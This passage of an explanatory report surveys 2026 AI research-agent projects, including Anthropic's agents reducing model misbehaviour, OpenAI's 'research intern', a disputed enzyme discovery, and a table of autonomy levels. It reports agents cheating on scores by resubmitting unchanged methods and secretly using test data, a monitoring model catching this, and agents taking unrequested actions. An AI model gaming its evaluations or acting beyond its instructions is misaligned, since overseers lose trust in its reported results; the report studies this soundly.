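It then combined the shares from three to five tests by taking their geometric mean, which means multiplying them together and taking the corresponding root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40% (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1). An agent therefore had to improve on every test to get a high score.

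Anthropic reports that the agents reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced the models' scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was unfair, as the researchers acknowledge, because the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents could keep trying, and their result was the best of about 150 attempts. With that many attempts, some of the highest scores will be partly luck.

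The agents' success may have depended more on repeated testing than on original ideas. Anthropic reports that 98% of the methods they proposed for one problem, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, used a single technique that other researchers had already published. A few agents also tried to raise their scores by cheating. Some resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, and others secretly used test data. A monitoring model found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs.

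The same model succeeded here and failed in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so its ability to run experiments seems to depend heavily on whether someone has already defined success. An agent that is given a score can discard bad methods without judging what makes research good. But the comparison isn't exact, because Chen and colleagues also built their scaffold for the task, used several agents at once, and set problems on which each attempt took little time.

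### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's researchers give agents a wider range of work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI bases this claim on its own measurements.

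In those measurements, the agents still had a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be anything from a small correction to a rescue, and the figure doesn't show how many tasks would have succeeded without one. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI used another agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

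People also did most of the work of choosing a question, the first step of an experiment. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI states that its staff set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. "Intern" is a fair description, because a good intern can run an experiment that someone else has chosen and ask for help when it goes wrong.

### The enzyme dispute

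In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. The agents picked out 20 promising enzymes, and one agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats beside the gene for one of them. According to Anthropic, its scientists gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents chose which leads to follow.

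Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team hadn't published its findings but had used Claude while working on them. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that Mestre had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the system. He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

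The dispute matters for judging Claude's ability because the agents may have noticed the pattern by analysing the database, which would be a useful ability in other searches, or they may have been looking for a system the network had already learned about in training. Mestre suspected the latter because the enzymes are rare, the repeated sequences are hard to distinguish from chance, and the agents had analysed data from the same 2022 experiment that his team had used. He had no proof and accepted that it could be a coincidence.

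Even if the agents searched independently, several people share the credit with them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. The company claimed only to have recognised the repeating DNA beside it as part of a possible new system. Anthropic's scientists chose the type of enzyme, gave the agents five examples, and tested the result in the laboratory. The agents wrote their own search software and found the pattern.

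Nobody yet knows what the system does. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes a biologist who called the results "very interesting" and preliminary, and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing. The agents found something worth investigating, but learning how it works will take more experiments, and people have done all the experiments so far.

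### Time, permission and goals

The projects differed in how much autonomy they gave the models, whether in time, permission or choice of goals.

| Case | Time without a person | Permission | Choice of goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Six rounds over six months, with people running the laboratory and changing the setup between rounds | Design mixtures within fixed limits, and later use a computer and the internet | Chose mixtures, but people set the aim |
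| Agents on unpublished questions | Up to six days, with a few interventions | Use the web, email and rented processors within a budget | Chose hypotheses and methods, but people set the question |
| Agents reducing bad behaviour | Up to 48 hours | Train small models after a monitor had approved the code | Chose training methods, but people set the targets and tests |
| OpenAI's research intern | Often interrupted on successful tasks of four to eight hours | Write code and run experiments inside the company | People set the priorities |
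| Claude's enzyme search | 21 hours | Search DNA databases and write software | Chose which leads to follow, but people set the type of enzyme |

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues worked alone for the longest, but more time wouldn't necessarily have helped them. They had committed to weak approaches within the first day and still had money left at the end.

None of the cases tested a model with every restriction removed. At Ginkgo, the restrictions probably made GPT-5 look more capable, because the software check stopped designs that would have failed. Other limits, which reduced agents' bad behaviour, were meant to keep them from getting a high score dishonestly. Agents in 2026 also took actions that nobody had asked for, so a system can act more independently than its own statements suggest.

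People chose the overall goal in all of these projects. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions. A model that says it could run experiments on its own may also be claiming that it could choose its own research questions, and these projects offer little evidence about that. The closest evidence comes from the agents working on unpublished questions, which were free to choose what to test next and mostly chose badly.
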